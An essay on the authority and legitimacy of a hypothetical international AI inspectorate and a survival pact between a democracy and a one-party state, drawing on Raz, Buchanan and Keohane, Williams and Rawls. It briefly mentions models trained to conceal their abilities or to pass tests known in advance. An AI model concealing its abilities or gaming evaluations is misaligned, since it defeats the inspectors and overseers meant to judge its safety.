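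This duty can change whether A should obey the inspectors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a missed dangerous run harms A's own people three times as much as a wrongful halt would, and harms people elsewhere another nine times as much. If only A's interests count, the ratio is three, which is below the threshold of 3.8, so A does better by ignoring the inspectors. If A has a duty to count harm to others equally, the ratio is 12, which is enough to justify obeying even when A's own experts object. The duty also weakens A's claim to decide for itself, since a state's independence gives it little right to choose how much danger foreigners will face.

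It also answers much of Darwall's objection. As Star and Delmas explain, Darwall thinks the normal justification thesis is plausible when the reasons an authority serves already make people accountable to one another. He adds that the authority then comes from this accountability, so Raz has not derived authority from anything simpler. If Darwall is right, a shared interest in survival would not be enough to give the inspectorate authority, but a shared duty to protect people might be.

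The people whom A endangers may demand that it stop being reckless, but this doesn't yet give the inspectors a right to halt a run for 30 days. Showing that someone could justifiably stop A by force wouldn't establish that right either. Raz pointed out that a person who knocked out and locked up people with a dangerous disease might be justified, but would not be exercising authority over them. By the same reasoning, B might be justified in sabotaging a data centre in A to prevent a disaster, but still have no right to A's obedience.

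The argument for the inspectorate's authority depends on the vagueness of the duty not to endanger people recklessly. States A and B may disagree about which runs are reckless, and the people in danger cannot inspect them. The two states therefore need a common body to decide what counts as too dangerous and apply that standard to both. If the inspectorate does this more reliably than either state would, and both generally obey it, A fails in its duty to the people it endangers when it defies an order to halt a run, even if the run turns out to have been safe.

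The inspectors can claim this authority only while they serve that duty. If they halt a safe run in A so that B's companies can catch up, they violate the dependence thesis, and under the service conception, A has no duty to obey. A would still have to prove what the inspectors had done. This is one reason to want a public standard for international institutions like the one Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006).

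## Would an AI pact meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard of legitimacy?

Suppose A and B both want an inspectorate, but A wants it to publish its findings and B wants it to keep them secret. Each would prefer either version to none, yet they may still end up with none, because agreeing that they need an inspectorate doesn't commit either to supporting a particular one. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that judgements of legitimacy help here, because people who disagree about the ideal institution can still agree that an existing one is good enough to deserve their support.

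Buchanan and Keohane define legitimacy as a right to rule. An institution has this right if its officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and if the people subject to those rules have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere. Those reasons can't depend on the merits of each rule. For example, a chess club member who has agreed to the club's rules has such a reason to follow even a rule she thinks is silly. This kind of reason is weaker than the binding duty that interested Raz.

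Buchanan and Keohane do not think self-interest can replace these moral reasons. People care whether an institution distributes its burdens fairly, so a company that loses a month's work to safety tests will ask whether its competitors face the same tests. Support based on moral reasons may also last when interests change, for instance after B gains a lead. But Buchanan and Keohane don't require an institution to be fully just, because people who disagree about justice could never unite behind an institution that had to meet that standard, and because the world is unlikely to become more just without effective institutions.

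### Where nobody gives orders

Buchanan and Keohane say that a rule about which side of the road to drive on raises no question of legitimacy, because its only purpose is coordination and people have little reason to disagree about which side to choose. The US–China incident channel is similar, since both governments need to use and answer the same line but neither has much reason to object to a particular one.

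Buchanan and Keohane's standard is for institutions, such as the World Trade Organization, that make rules and attach significant consequences to breaking them. The American and Chinese arrangements of 2026 give no orders, so the standard doesn't apply to them. Someone who calls them illegitimate probably means that they are unwise or useless. If the two governments created a body that could penalise either of them for failing to report an incident, the standard would apply to that body.

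The parts of the standard can still serve as a checklist for the dialogue and channel, and as a test of the example pact. In the table, as before, A is a liberal democracy and a single party governs B.

| Part of the standard | Dialogue and incident channel | Example pact |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing consent of democratic states | Not needed, since nobody receives orders | A's consent counts, but B's does not |
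| Minimal moral acceptability | No evidence of serious injustice | Met if the inspectors respect basic human rights |
| Comparative benefit | Probably better than no contact, but unproven | High if the inspectors are skilled and the alternative is a race |
| Institutional integrity | Too early to judge, though the status of the November round was unclear | Met if the inspectors apply the same rules to both states |
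| Transparency and accountability | Public aims, but no public definition of an incident | In doubt, because much of the work would be secret |

### Whose consent counts?

On a traditional view, an institution is legitimate if states have created it by consent under international law. The example pact would pass this test once A and B ratified it. Buchanan and Keohane reject this view because many states are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' human rights, and states that lack legitimacy cannot confer it on an institution by consenting to it.

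Buchanan and Keohane consider the argument that requiring every state's consent would protect weak states from strong ones. They answer that this requirement would also give tyrannies a veto, and that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful ones inside institutions, where the weak are in the majority, than outside them. That answer would not reassure weak states about the example pact, since its inspectorate gives them no seats.

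Buchanan and Keohane give more weight to the consent of democratic states, but they don't think it is enough to make an institution legitimate. A weak democracy may have no realistic alternative to joining an institution such as the WTO. Officials also make many decisions that voters never approved. A's legislature might ratify the compute limit without knowing which test results will lead the inspectors to halt a run three years later. And A's voters may ignore harm to foreigners.

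Buchanan and Keohane strongly presume that an institution is probably illegitimate if democracies that respect their citizens' rights do not continue to consent to it. But a democracy fighting an unjust war would not discredit an institution for restraining such wars just by opposing it. A and B could keep A's consent current by requiring A's legislature to reaffirm the pact every few years.

B's leaders can object that if A withdrew its consent, the pact would be presumed illegitimate, but if B withdrew, it would not, even though B accepts the same limits and inspectors. Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, defends state consent more generally, arguing that it protects international order against the rule of the strongest and that the United Nations would not exist without a commitment to it. He also asks how democracies can justify dealing with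 governments whose consent counts for nothing.

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf raised a related objection in his published comments on *Governance and Legitimacy* (Keohane 2007), a lecture that adapted the standard for places with weak governments. If liberal democracy is the only model, Scharpf said, every non-Western regime must count as illegitimate, however capable it becomes. By contrast, he said, Rawls accepted some non-liberal societies as "decent peoples".

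Part of the answer to B is that its consent still matters as a promise, which A can hold B to whether or not B's government had any legitimacy to pass on. But B is unlikely to endorse a public standard that ranks its consent below A's. Buchanan and Keohane wanted the standard to be usable by people with diverse moral views, and also to help "citizens committed to democratic principles". It can help A's voters decide whether to support the inspectorate, but A and B could share it only if they weakened the requirement of democratic consent.

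### Can the wish to survive supply the moral minimum?

For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution is minimally acceptable if it does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating human rights. They understand these rights as protections for basic human interests against the usual threats. Theorists who share this understanding disagree about the full list of rights, but agree that it includes physical security, subsistence, and a right to liberty that at least rules out slavery, servitude and forced occupations.

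The wish to survive supports some of this, because people who want to live also want food and protection from violence. But as Hart admitted, a society can survive while sacrificing some of its members, whereas a right belongs to each person. Suppose the inspectors discover that 40 engineers know how to make a model conceal its abilities, and propose to confine them to a guarded town for life and make them work only on approved projects. This might make everyone else safer, and the survival norm does not forbid it. But it would violate the engineers' right to liberty, so an inspectorate that kept doing it would fail the moral minimum. That minimum therefore assumes agreement on more than a shared wish to survive.

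The states need not agree on much more, however. The three rights do not include elections or a free press, and they resemble the prohibitions that Walzer expected to find in most moralities. China's government has called the right to subsistence the most important human right since its first white paper on the subject in 1991. Governments also do not need to share a theory of rights. Buchanan (2018) leaves open whether the best justification for international human rights law depends on moral human rights, or whether moral duties or basic moral values would be enough. An official in B who dislikes talk of individual rights could still believe that the state has a duty not to enslave anyone.

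Schaffer argues that this foundation is weak because Buchanan and Keohane rely on agreement among a small group of philosophers, while other people disagree about what the basic rights are and even about whether human rights exist. Buchanan (2008), in *Human Rights and the Legitimacy of the International Order*, accepted that philosophy alone could not justify human rights. He thought it also mattered how well legal institutions let people specify, contest and revise them. That is a reasonable account of how agreement could grow, but B's citizens can contribute little to that agreement if they cannot safely criticise their government.

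The moral minimum concerns what the inspectorate itself does. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution must do something merely because it has the resources and nobody else is doing it. Inspectors who find a surveillance system in one of B's data centres do not automatically have a duty to shut it down. But they would commit an injustice themselves if they handed engineers' private messages to B's secret police. They would also fall below the minimum if they repeatedly approved moving dangerous training runs to a poor country, because the people there have a right to physical security too.

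### How much can a grim alternative excuse?

An institution has comparative benefit if it provides something valuable that people cannot get without it. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching to it would not be too disruptive. The example pact must therefore be better than an unrestricted race and not much worse than another pact that A and B could easily have made. Suppose that hiring evaluators from Switzerland and Singapore would halve the number of dangerous runs the inspectors missed. If A and B refused only because they disliked outsiders, people could reasonably doubt that safety was their main purpose.

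Schaffer asks whose benefit counts under the standard. A wrongful halt might delay a medicine that patients in a third country need, while the extra safety benefits everyone. States and individuals may also gain and lose from different arrangements, and he finds no guidance in the standard on how to weigh their interests.

An institution lacks integrity if it persistently departs from its own procedures or goals. One of Buchanan and Keohane's examples is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. In the 1990s, the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending rules for countries with powerful patrons. The AI inspectors would do something similar if they halted small companies' runs but overlooked the same evidence at a government's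 favourite company.

Buchanan and Keohane call the moral minimum, comparative benefit and integrity "counting principles", meaning that the more of them an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. They allow that an institution might fail one or two and still be legitimate if there is no acceptable alternative, life without it would be bad enough, and it has the means and the will to improve. Supporters of an AI inspectorate could use this exception to excuse almost any failing, because they could argue that going without the inspectorate risks human extinction.

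Keohane set a firmer limit in his 2007 lecture, where he treated moral acceptability and comparative benefit as indispensable and the other requirements as matters of degree. He tentatively placed Pervez Musharraf's undemocratic government in Pakistan above the threshold of legitimacy, because its likely successors could be much worse. He placed Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe below it, because Mugabe's own earlier rule had shown that the country could be governed better. Andrew Jackson's administration was frank about driving Native Americans from their land, but Keohane thought its frankness could not make up for the injustice. By this ranking, the fear of catastrophe might excuse an inspectorate that broke some of its own procedures, but not the guarded town.

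### Can outsiders judge a secret inspectorate?

Buchanan and Keohane say that accountability requires standards, information about whether officials meet them, and someone who can penalise officials who do not. They point out that most institutions are already accountable to somebody. The World Bank has traditionally answered to its largest donors, which does little for the people affected by its loans. The example inspectorate would likewise answer to states A and B, and neither government represents the people in other countries whom a dangerous model could kill.

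Buchanan and Keohane therefore want outsiders to be able to question what an institution is for and whom it answers to. Journalists, campaigners and independent scientists need information to do this, as do official overseers. Releasing information also gives officials a reason to behave well, because they cannot predict which scattered facts somebody will put together. If an institution persistently refuses to release it, outsiders may presume the institution is illegitimate, just as a buyer suspects a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic look at the car.

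But AI inspectors would have good reasons to keep some information secret. A developer who knew their tests in advance could train a model to pass them. A detailed report on how a model had helped to design a pathogen could be useful to terrorists. B would also refuse to admit inspectors who might reveal where its armed forces kept their chips.

Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can do harm; for example, negotiators may take more aggressive positions when the public is watching. They still defend a "very strong but rebuttable presumption of transparency". They argue that deeper public discussion can correct the harm done by too much openness, while the public has no democratic remedy for secret decisions by unaccountable officials. Discussion may well correct the harm done by aggressive negotiating, but it cannot undo the publication of instructions for making a pathogen. The presumption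 should be weaker than they suggest for information of that kind.

The public can learn much about the inspectors' conduct without seeing dangerous information. The inspectors could publish how many runs they had halted in each state, for how long, and how often later tests had confirmed their suspicions. Under New START, the United States published totals of both sides' deployed warheads while the detailed data stayed confidential. A used-car buyer who knows nothing about engines can rely on a mechanic who doesn't work for the dealer. Similarly, experts with security clearance who worked for neither government could examine the secret files and report publicly on whether the inspectors had followed their own rules.

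This would work better in A than in B. A's legislators could question the experts, and its journalists could look for people who disagreed with them. If B had no independent press or legislature, most of the public criticism would concern what the inspectors did in A. The inspectors might then pay more attention to complaints from A than to injustices in B.

Information also achieves little if nobody can act on it. Schaffer argues that officials are accountable only if somebody can penalize them for failing. Choe's *Just International Normative Structure* (2012) finds that Buchanan and Keohane neither require impartial review of an institution's decisions nor provide ways to enforce their standard. A six-week appeal would come too late for a company facing a 30-day halt, so the example pact would need a separate panel that could overrule the inspectors within days.

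### Choosing a standard the parties can share

Schaffer's most general criticism is that Buchanan and Keohane treat political disagreement as a lack of knowledge. He is partly right about AI, since more test results won't reconcile governments that accept different levels of risk. But many disputes under the pact would be factual, such as whether a model is concealing its abilities, and reliable information could settle some of them.

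Choe objects that the standard describes a well-governed institution and gives no clear point at which a badly governed one becomes illegitimate. This matters in practice to an engineer in A who is ordered to stop a run. She can support the inspectorate more or less strongly, but she must either stop the run or let it continue. Keohane's ranking helps her if the inspectorate has committed grave injustices or brings no benefit, but helps less if it is useful yet too secretive.

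Buchanan later developed a more flexible account, the "metacoordination view", in *The Heart of Human Rights* (2013). As Cruft explains in a review essay, this view holds that the standards of legitimacy are the moral standards people think it appropriate to require of an institution. People have to coordinate on a standard for judging an institution before they can coordinate their support for it, and different institutions may need different standards. A and B could agree to judge their inspectorate by its accuracy, even-handedness and respect for the three basic rights, without requiring democratic consent.

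This gives B a better answer than the 2006 standard did, but it leaves open who has to agree. The two governments alone could settle on a standard that ignored everyone else, but if everyone whom AI endangers must agree, they may never reach one. It is also unclear whether the standard has to be morally defensible. If it doesn't, A and B could agree to ignore the engineers in the guarded town.

### The democratic alternative

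Some political theorists think global institutions should be democratic, and the most ambitious version of this view would give every person in the world an equal say in them. Buchanan and Keohane reply that the world has no political structure that could support such a democracy, and no public that regularly debates common problems and sees itself as entitled to decide together how to handle them. A federation of existing states would not solve this, because many of its members would be undemocratic.

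The philosopher Thomas Christiano also opposes global democracy, partly because people in different countries usually have unequal stakes in a common decision. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, thinks a more basic reason exists. People have a duty to submit to common rules only if they cannot treat one another justly without such rules, and states can mostly avoid wronging foreigners by limiting the effects of their actions. He suggests that climate policy may be one of the few matters in which everyone has a roughly equal stake.

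AI that could kill everyone may be another. States need common rules for it because they disagree about which training runs are reckless, but that need does not create the parliament or the worldwide public that a global democracy would require. Lefkowitz adds that international rules can pass Raz's test, and so have some legitimacy, even if they were not made democratically or by free and fair agreement.

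In *Moral Cosmopolitanism and Democratic Values*, Held and Maffettone defend a more modest role for democracy. They distinguish democratic procedures, such as majority voting, from democratic values, such as accountability and giving people a voice in decisions that affect them. An institution can serve those values without holding elections. They acknowledge that Buchanan and Keohane already include some of these values in their standard, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

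A and B could apply this idea by letting people in any country submit evidence that a training run was dangerous, and by requiring the inspectors to answer publicly when that was safe. Scientists and governments of other states could then raise objections, but they would have no vote. B could accept this without holding elections at home, but its citizens could hardly use it if they risked prison for contradicting their government.

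## Does signing a survival pact make an authoritarian government more legitimate?

A democracy that signs the example pact with a one-party state accepts that the party's leaders can speak for everyone who lives there. Critics of such agreements fear that signing will also help those leaders stay in power. Three claims need separate arguments: that the pact is legitimate, that the government may sign it for its people, and that the government has the right to rule them.

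The example pact could meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard, and B's leaders could be the only people able to sign it, without their right to govern B becoming any less doubtful. Suppose a man has taken his young niece from her mother without permission, and the girl develops appendicitis. A surgeon is right to operate, and if the hospital can't reach the mother, it may accept the uncle's signature on the consent form, but he still has no right to keep the child.

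A government may be able to convince its citizens that a treaty proves its legitimacy, even though an uncle could not convince the police that a consent form proves he has custody. What people come to believe therefore matters too.

### Who can sign for a country?

International lawyers decide who speaks for a state mainly by asking who controls it. *Akehurst's Modern Introduction to International Law* (Malanczuk, 1997) lists effective control by a government as an element of statehood, alongside a territory, a population and the capacity to deal with other states, but does not list free elections. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign a treaty without presenting separate proof of authority.

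The classic case concerns Federico Tinoco, who seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and fell two years later. The next government cancelled his contracts, and Britain, which had never recognised Tinoco's government, claimed compensation for British companies. In 1923 the arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, held that Tinoco's government could bind the country because it had actually governed. But he ruled that Costa Rica did not have to repay money a bank had advanced, because the bank knew Tinoco would spend it on himself in exile.

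Lawyers can describe this practice as neutral, but the public may not see it that way. In 1980 Britain stopped formally recognising new governments, partly because people took recognition as approval despite official explanations. Control of a country also does not always secure its UN seat. After Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in 2021, the UN left the seat with that government's ambassador.

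The philosopher Thomas Pogge objects to the international privileges that the practice gives people who seize power. In *Global Institutions and the Role of Resources* (2006), he named four, concerning loans, treaties, arms and natural resources. To explain the resource privilege, he compared a gang that takes over a warehouse with a group that overthrows an elected government, in *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right* (2007). Someone who buys the warehouse's goods from the gang doesn't become their owner, but courts everywhere will protect the title of someone who buys the country's oil from the group. Pogge thinks such privileges help rulers stay in power and encourage others to attempt coups.

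His criticism applies less strongly to a survival pact than to a loan. A dictator can spend borrowed money on a palace and leave later governments to repay it, whereas a limit on dangerous training runs protects the population as well as binding it. The criticism applies more strongly if A rewards B's rulers for signing. Wenar's *Property Rights and the Resource Curse* (2008) describes how rulers use oil and mineral revenue to pay for spies, weapons and security forces, and how they rely less on taxpayers as a result. It cites a survey of 141 countries over forty years, in which a 1 per cent rise in dependence on natural resources could make authoritarian government nearly 8 per cent more likely. A compute limit alone brings B's rulers no such income, but if A rewarded them with advanced chips, they could use the chips to track their critics.

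### Williams on safety and the right to rule

The British philosopher Bernard Williams's account of the right to rule, like the survival norm, starts from safety. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams, 2005) says that the "first" political question is how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. People can't settle any other political question, or even raise one, until they have some answer to this one, and they have to keep answering it as circumstances change. If AI could kill millions of people, a government that ignored the danger would be failing at its most basic task.

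Sleat explains in *Bernard Williams and the Possibility of Realist Political Theory* that keeping order is necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient. A ruler who keeps order by terror has become part of the problem the state was supposed to solve. Williams therefore adds a "basic legitimation demand" that a state must justify its power to each of its subjects. Being able to coerce them is not a justification.

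He illustrates this with the Helots, whom the Spartans held in bondage. Spartan officials at one time renewed a declaration of war on them when taking office. Since the Spartans openly treated the Helots as enemies, Helots who revolted were simply fighting back. Most governments, by contrast, say that their subjects would be wrong to resist, and anyone who says that to a person he is coercing owes her a reason.

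Under what Williams calls the critical theory principle, people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. He admits that it is hard to tell when this has happened.

Protection from an AI catastrophe could justify some of what B's government does to its subjects, but not all of it. Officials can justify ordering an engineer to stop a training run by pointing to her own safety. They can't justify imprisoning a journalist for criticising the party that way, because the government could sign the same pact and still let him write. A member of a persecuted minority may fear the police more than any machine. The pact would remove one danger to her life, but the state would remain the main one. In 2022, for example, the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to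 crimes against humanity, which China denies.

An authoritarian government deserves less credit for signing a survival pact if its own laboratories created the danger. It already owed people an end to that danger, just as a factory owner who is poisoning a town's river owes it to the town to stop. Meeting that obligation doesn't give either of them a right to govern.

Williams thought legitimacy comes in degrees, so the pact could add a little. It would help B's government justify its power over AI laboratories, but not its power over journalists. Even that help depends on evidence people can check. If state media exaggerated the danger and the police arrested scientists who disagreed, public gratitude for the pact would fail the critical theory principle. Williams says liberals value free speech in the first instance because citizens and others need to know whether the state is meeting the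 demand. Published inspection results would serve the same purpose, though only for AI.

Critics have accused Williams of relying on hidden moral claims and of having an unrealistic idea of political rule. Hall (2015) rejects both charges in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*. B's leaders might ask why they owe a justification to every subject and not just to the people as a whole. Williams can answer that they demand obedience from every subject. They could avoid owing some subjects a justification by declaring them enemies, as Sparta did, but they would then have to stop claiming any authority over those subjects.

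### Decent peoples and outlaw states

Williams accepted that some non-liberal states today might be legitimate to some extent. He thought this depended partly on who accepts the official justification, and on whether the government can sustain it without more coercion once people hear it criticized.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls set more specific conditions. A decent people need not be liberal or democratic, but it must not be aggressive and must respect basic human rights. Its legal system must aim at the good of all its members, and its government must consult them through their groups and allow some dissent. An outlaw state refuses to comply with reasonable rules between peoples, for instance by going to war whenever this serves its interests. Liberal peoples owe decent peoples, but not outlaw states, respect as equals in good standing.

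Keeping the example pact would be evidence that B is not reckless towards foreigners. It would show almost nothing about whether B consults its people or respects their rights, so the pact could not turn an outlaw state into a decent one.

Rawls left room for such a pact. In a 1993 essay, also called *The Law of Peoples*, he wrote that law-abiding societies could at best reach a modus vivendi with expansionist outlaw regimes, and that they had duties to the people living under those regimes but not to the rulers. On this view, one state could sign for the sake of its rival's people without calling the rival government decent. Williams disliked Rawls's phrase "a mere modus vivendi" because he thought people who had one were already lucky.

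### Do agreements keep authoritarian governments in power?

Whatever philosophers conclude about B's right to rule, its government may persuade people that the pact confirms that right. Christian von Soest and Julia Grauvogel used experts' assessments of 98 countries between 1991 and 2010 to study how authoritarian governments justify their rule. Closed regimes relied mainly on ideology, founding myths and the leader's personal qualities, while those that held elections pointed to their procedures. Both kinds also claimed success in providing prosperity and security, and some used their international role to win support at home. The assessments don't show that citizens believed these claims.

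A survival pact would let an authoritarian government claim that it has made its people safer and raised the country's standing abroad. The gain in standing is probably larger, because people can see a summit but not a catastrophe that was averted. The Strategist argues that China's work on AI governance is designed to present it as a responsible global leader. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Xi gave Trump a rare airport welcome and a hug, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China announced greater cooperation on AI in its account of the talks before Washington had published its own. Trump also endorsed Xi's continued rule, telling him that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things".

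Research on international organisations offers some evidence about whether such support prolongs a regime's life. Debre (2025), in *Five Questions on How Dictators' Clubs are Defending Autocracy*, discusses how authoritarian governments cooperate to protect their rule. In her statistical work on 120 authoritarian regimes and 70 regional organisations between 1946 and 2010, regimes were less likely to give way to democracy the more authoritarian the other members of their organisation were. She estimates that regimes lasted about 40 years in a relatively democratic organisation and about 70 in a highly authoritarian one.

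Membership in a regional organisation did not protect rulers from rivals within their own system. Southern African governments supported Robert Mugabe during Zimbabwe's 2008 election crisis, but their regional organisation did nothing when his own party and army removed him in 2017. Richer organisations did not protect their members any better, which suggests that diplomatic support may matter more than money.

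Cottiero and Haggard (2022) combined cross-national statistics with an analysis of 29 of the most authoritarian regional organisations. They found that membership in deeply authoritarian organisations was associated with movement towards autocracy. Obydenkova argues in *Understanding Authoritarian Regionalism* that bodies such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organization can stabilise authoritarian rule even when they do little for their members' economies.

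None of this proves that membership causes regimes to last. Governments choose which organisations to join, and autocrats who are already secure may tend to join the same ones. *The Dictators' Club*, a CIA review of Debre's book, points out that most explanations of why autocracies last concern conditions inside the country.

The findings also concern groups of mostly authoritarian neighbours, whereas the example pact joins a one-party state to a democracy. But Debre thinks authoritarian organisations help their members partly by protecting them from outside interference. If A, the democracy, stopped criticising B's treatment of its citizens in order to save the pact, it would give B's rulers some of that protection.

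### What happened after Helsinki

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is the best-known agreement in which democracies seemed to strengthen authoritarian rulers. Western governments had resisted talks on European security in the 1950s and 1960s because they thought the talks would help the Soviet Union, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. The Act, which 35 states signed, gave the Soviet Union a promise to respect Europe's existing frontiers and gave Western governments promises about human rights and contact between people in East and West.

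Some American critics of President Ford's decision to sign the Helsinki Final Act said that taking part amounted to "tacit recognition" of Soviet control over Eastern Europe, while others said that the declarations were meaningless because nobody could enforce them. *Jerry, Don't Go*, a history of the American opposition, records that the Soviets claimed a triumph. Many critics wrongly believed that the Act formally recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the United States continued to refuse to recognise. Their mistake shows that people can take an agreement as an endorsement even when its text does not give one.

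Dissidents then used the human rights promises in the Helsinki Final Act to challenge the governments that had made them. Soviet newspapers printed the Act, and in May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and others founded a group in Moscow to report violations of it. In January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents cited it in Charter 77, which called on their government to respect its commitments. The police arrested many of these dissidents. Orlov went to a labour camp, and his group dissolved itself in 1982. But the Act had provided for follow-up conferences, where Western diplomats raised such cases.

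The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Act helped bring down communist rule. Economic failure and Gorbachev's refusal to use force probably mattered more, and the Soviet government lasted 16 years after signing. Still, the Act did not give that government the lasting acceptance that critics of the Act had feared. This was partly because the Act went beyond the shared interest in avoiding war. Besides provisions on frontiers and troop movements, it included the human rights promises that Orlov quoted.

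### Refuse or sign?

A supporter of democracy can give serious reasons for refusing a survival pact with B. To enforce a compute limit, B's government would have to register data centres and supervise engineers, and it could use the same powers against independent companies and critics. A would also have a reason to keep B's regime in power, because a revolution might bring in leaders who rejected the pact. Future AI systems might make surveillance so effective that nobody could ever remove B's ruling party. If the pact helped the party stay in power until then, B's people could lose their freedom permanently.

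But people under B's government need protection from AI too, and most of them did not choose their rulers. If A refuses to sign because those rulers are oppressive, the people they oppress will bear much of the risk. Refusal may not weaken the rulers either. The United States withheld recognition from the Soviet government until 1933 and from the People's Republic of China until 1979, and both governments stayed in power during those years.

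Suppose that over ten years the pact would reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point and raise the chance that B's regime was still in power by five points. Many of B's citizens might accept that exchange, because people who survive can still replace the regime later. Those who expected the regime to become permanent, or to murder their own community, might refuse.

The case for signing therefore depends on how much the pact reduces the danger. It is strong for a pact that stops reckless training runs, because both populations gain a great deal. It is much weaker for the arrangements of 2026, which gave both leaders summits and ceremonies but did not stop anyone from doing anything dangerous.

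### Terms that limit the endorsement

A and B could write the pact so that it gives B's rulers less to boast about.

| Term | What it would prevent | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer that signing implies no approval | A legal argument that A has endorsed the regime | B's media can leave it out |
| A narrow scope, limited to dangerous AI | A claim that A accepts B's political doctrine | It gives B's citizens no rights to cite |
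| A clause preserving each side's freedom to criticise | A bargain in which A keeps quiet about abuses | A may keep quiet anyway |
| No payment in chips or surveillance tools | Direct help with repression | B may refuse to sign |
| Signature by officials, without a summit | A propaganda success for B's leaders | Only the leaders may have the power to settle disputes |

A state can sign a treaty with a government while denying that this makes the government legitimate, though lawyers accept that distinction more readily than other people do. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests could be signed in Washington, London or Moscow. East Germany signed in Moscow and took on the same duties as everyone else, while the United States still refused to recognise it. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 set minimum rules for civil wars and state that applying them does not change the legal status of the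 parties. A government can therefore agree to spare captured rebels without accepting that they have any right to rule.

Disclaimers have less effect on what the public believes. The February 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban stated in its title, and repeatedly in its text, that the United States did not recognise the Taliban as a state. Critics still complained that the talks had raised the Taliban's standing and excluded the Afghan government. The Taliban took Kabul 18 months later, though the American withdrawal contributed far more to this than any gain in prestige.

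Limiting the pact to safety makes it easier for B to sign and harder to present as praise for the party, but it also removes the kind of promise that Orlov and the Czechoslovak dissidents used. A and B could recover a little of this by promising not to punish engineers who report dangerous runs to the inspectors. The clause would help reveal cheating, so A could defend it as part of the survival norm rather than as a demand that B become a democracy. It would also give some of B's citizens a written promise from their government. B might break that promise, as the Soviet government did with Orlov, but A and the inspectors would then have a right under the pact to complain.
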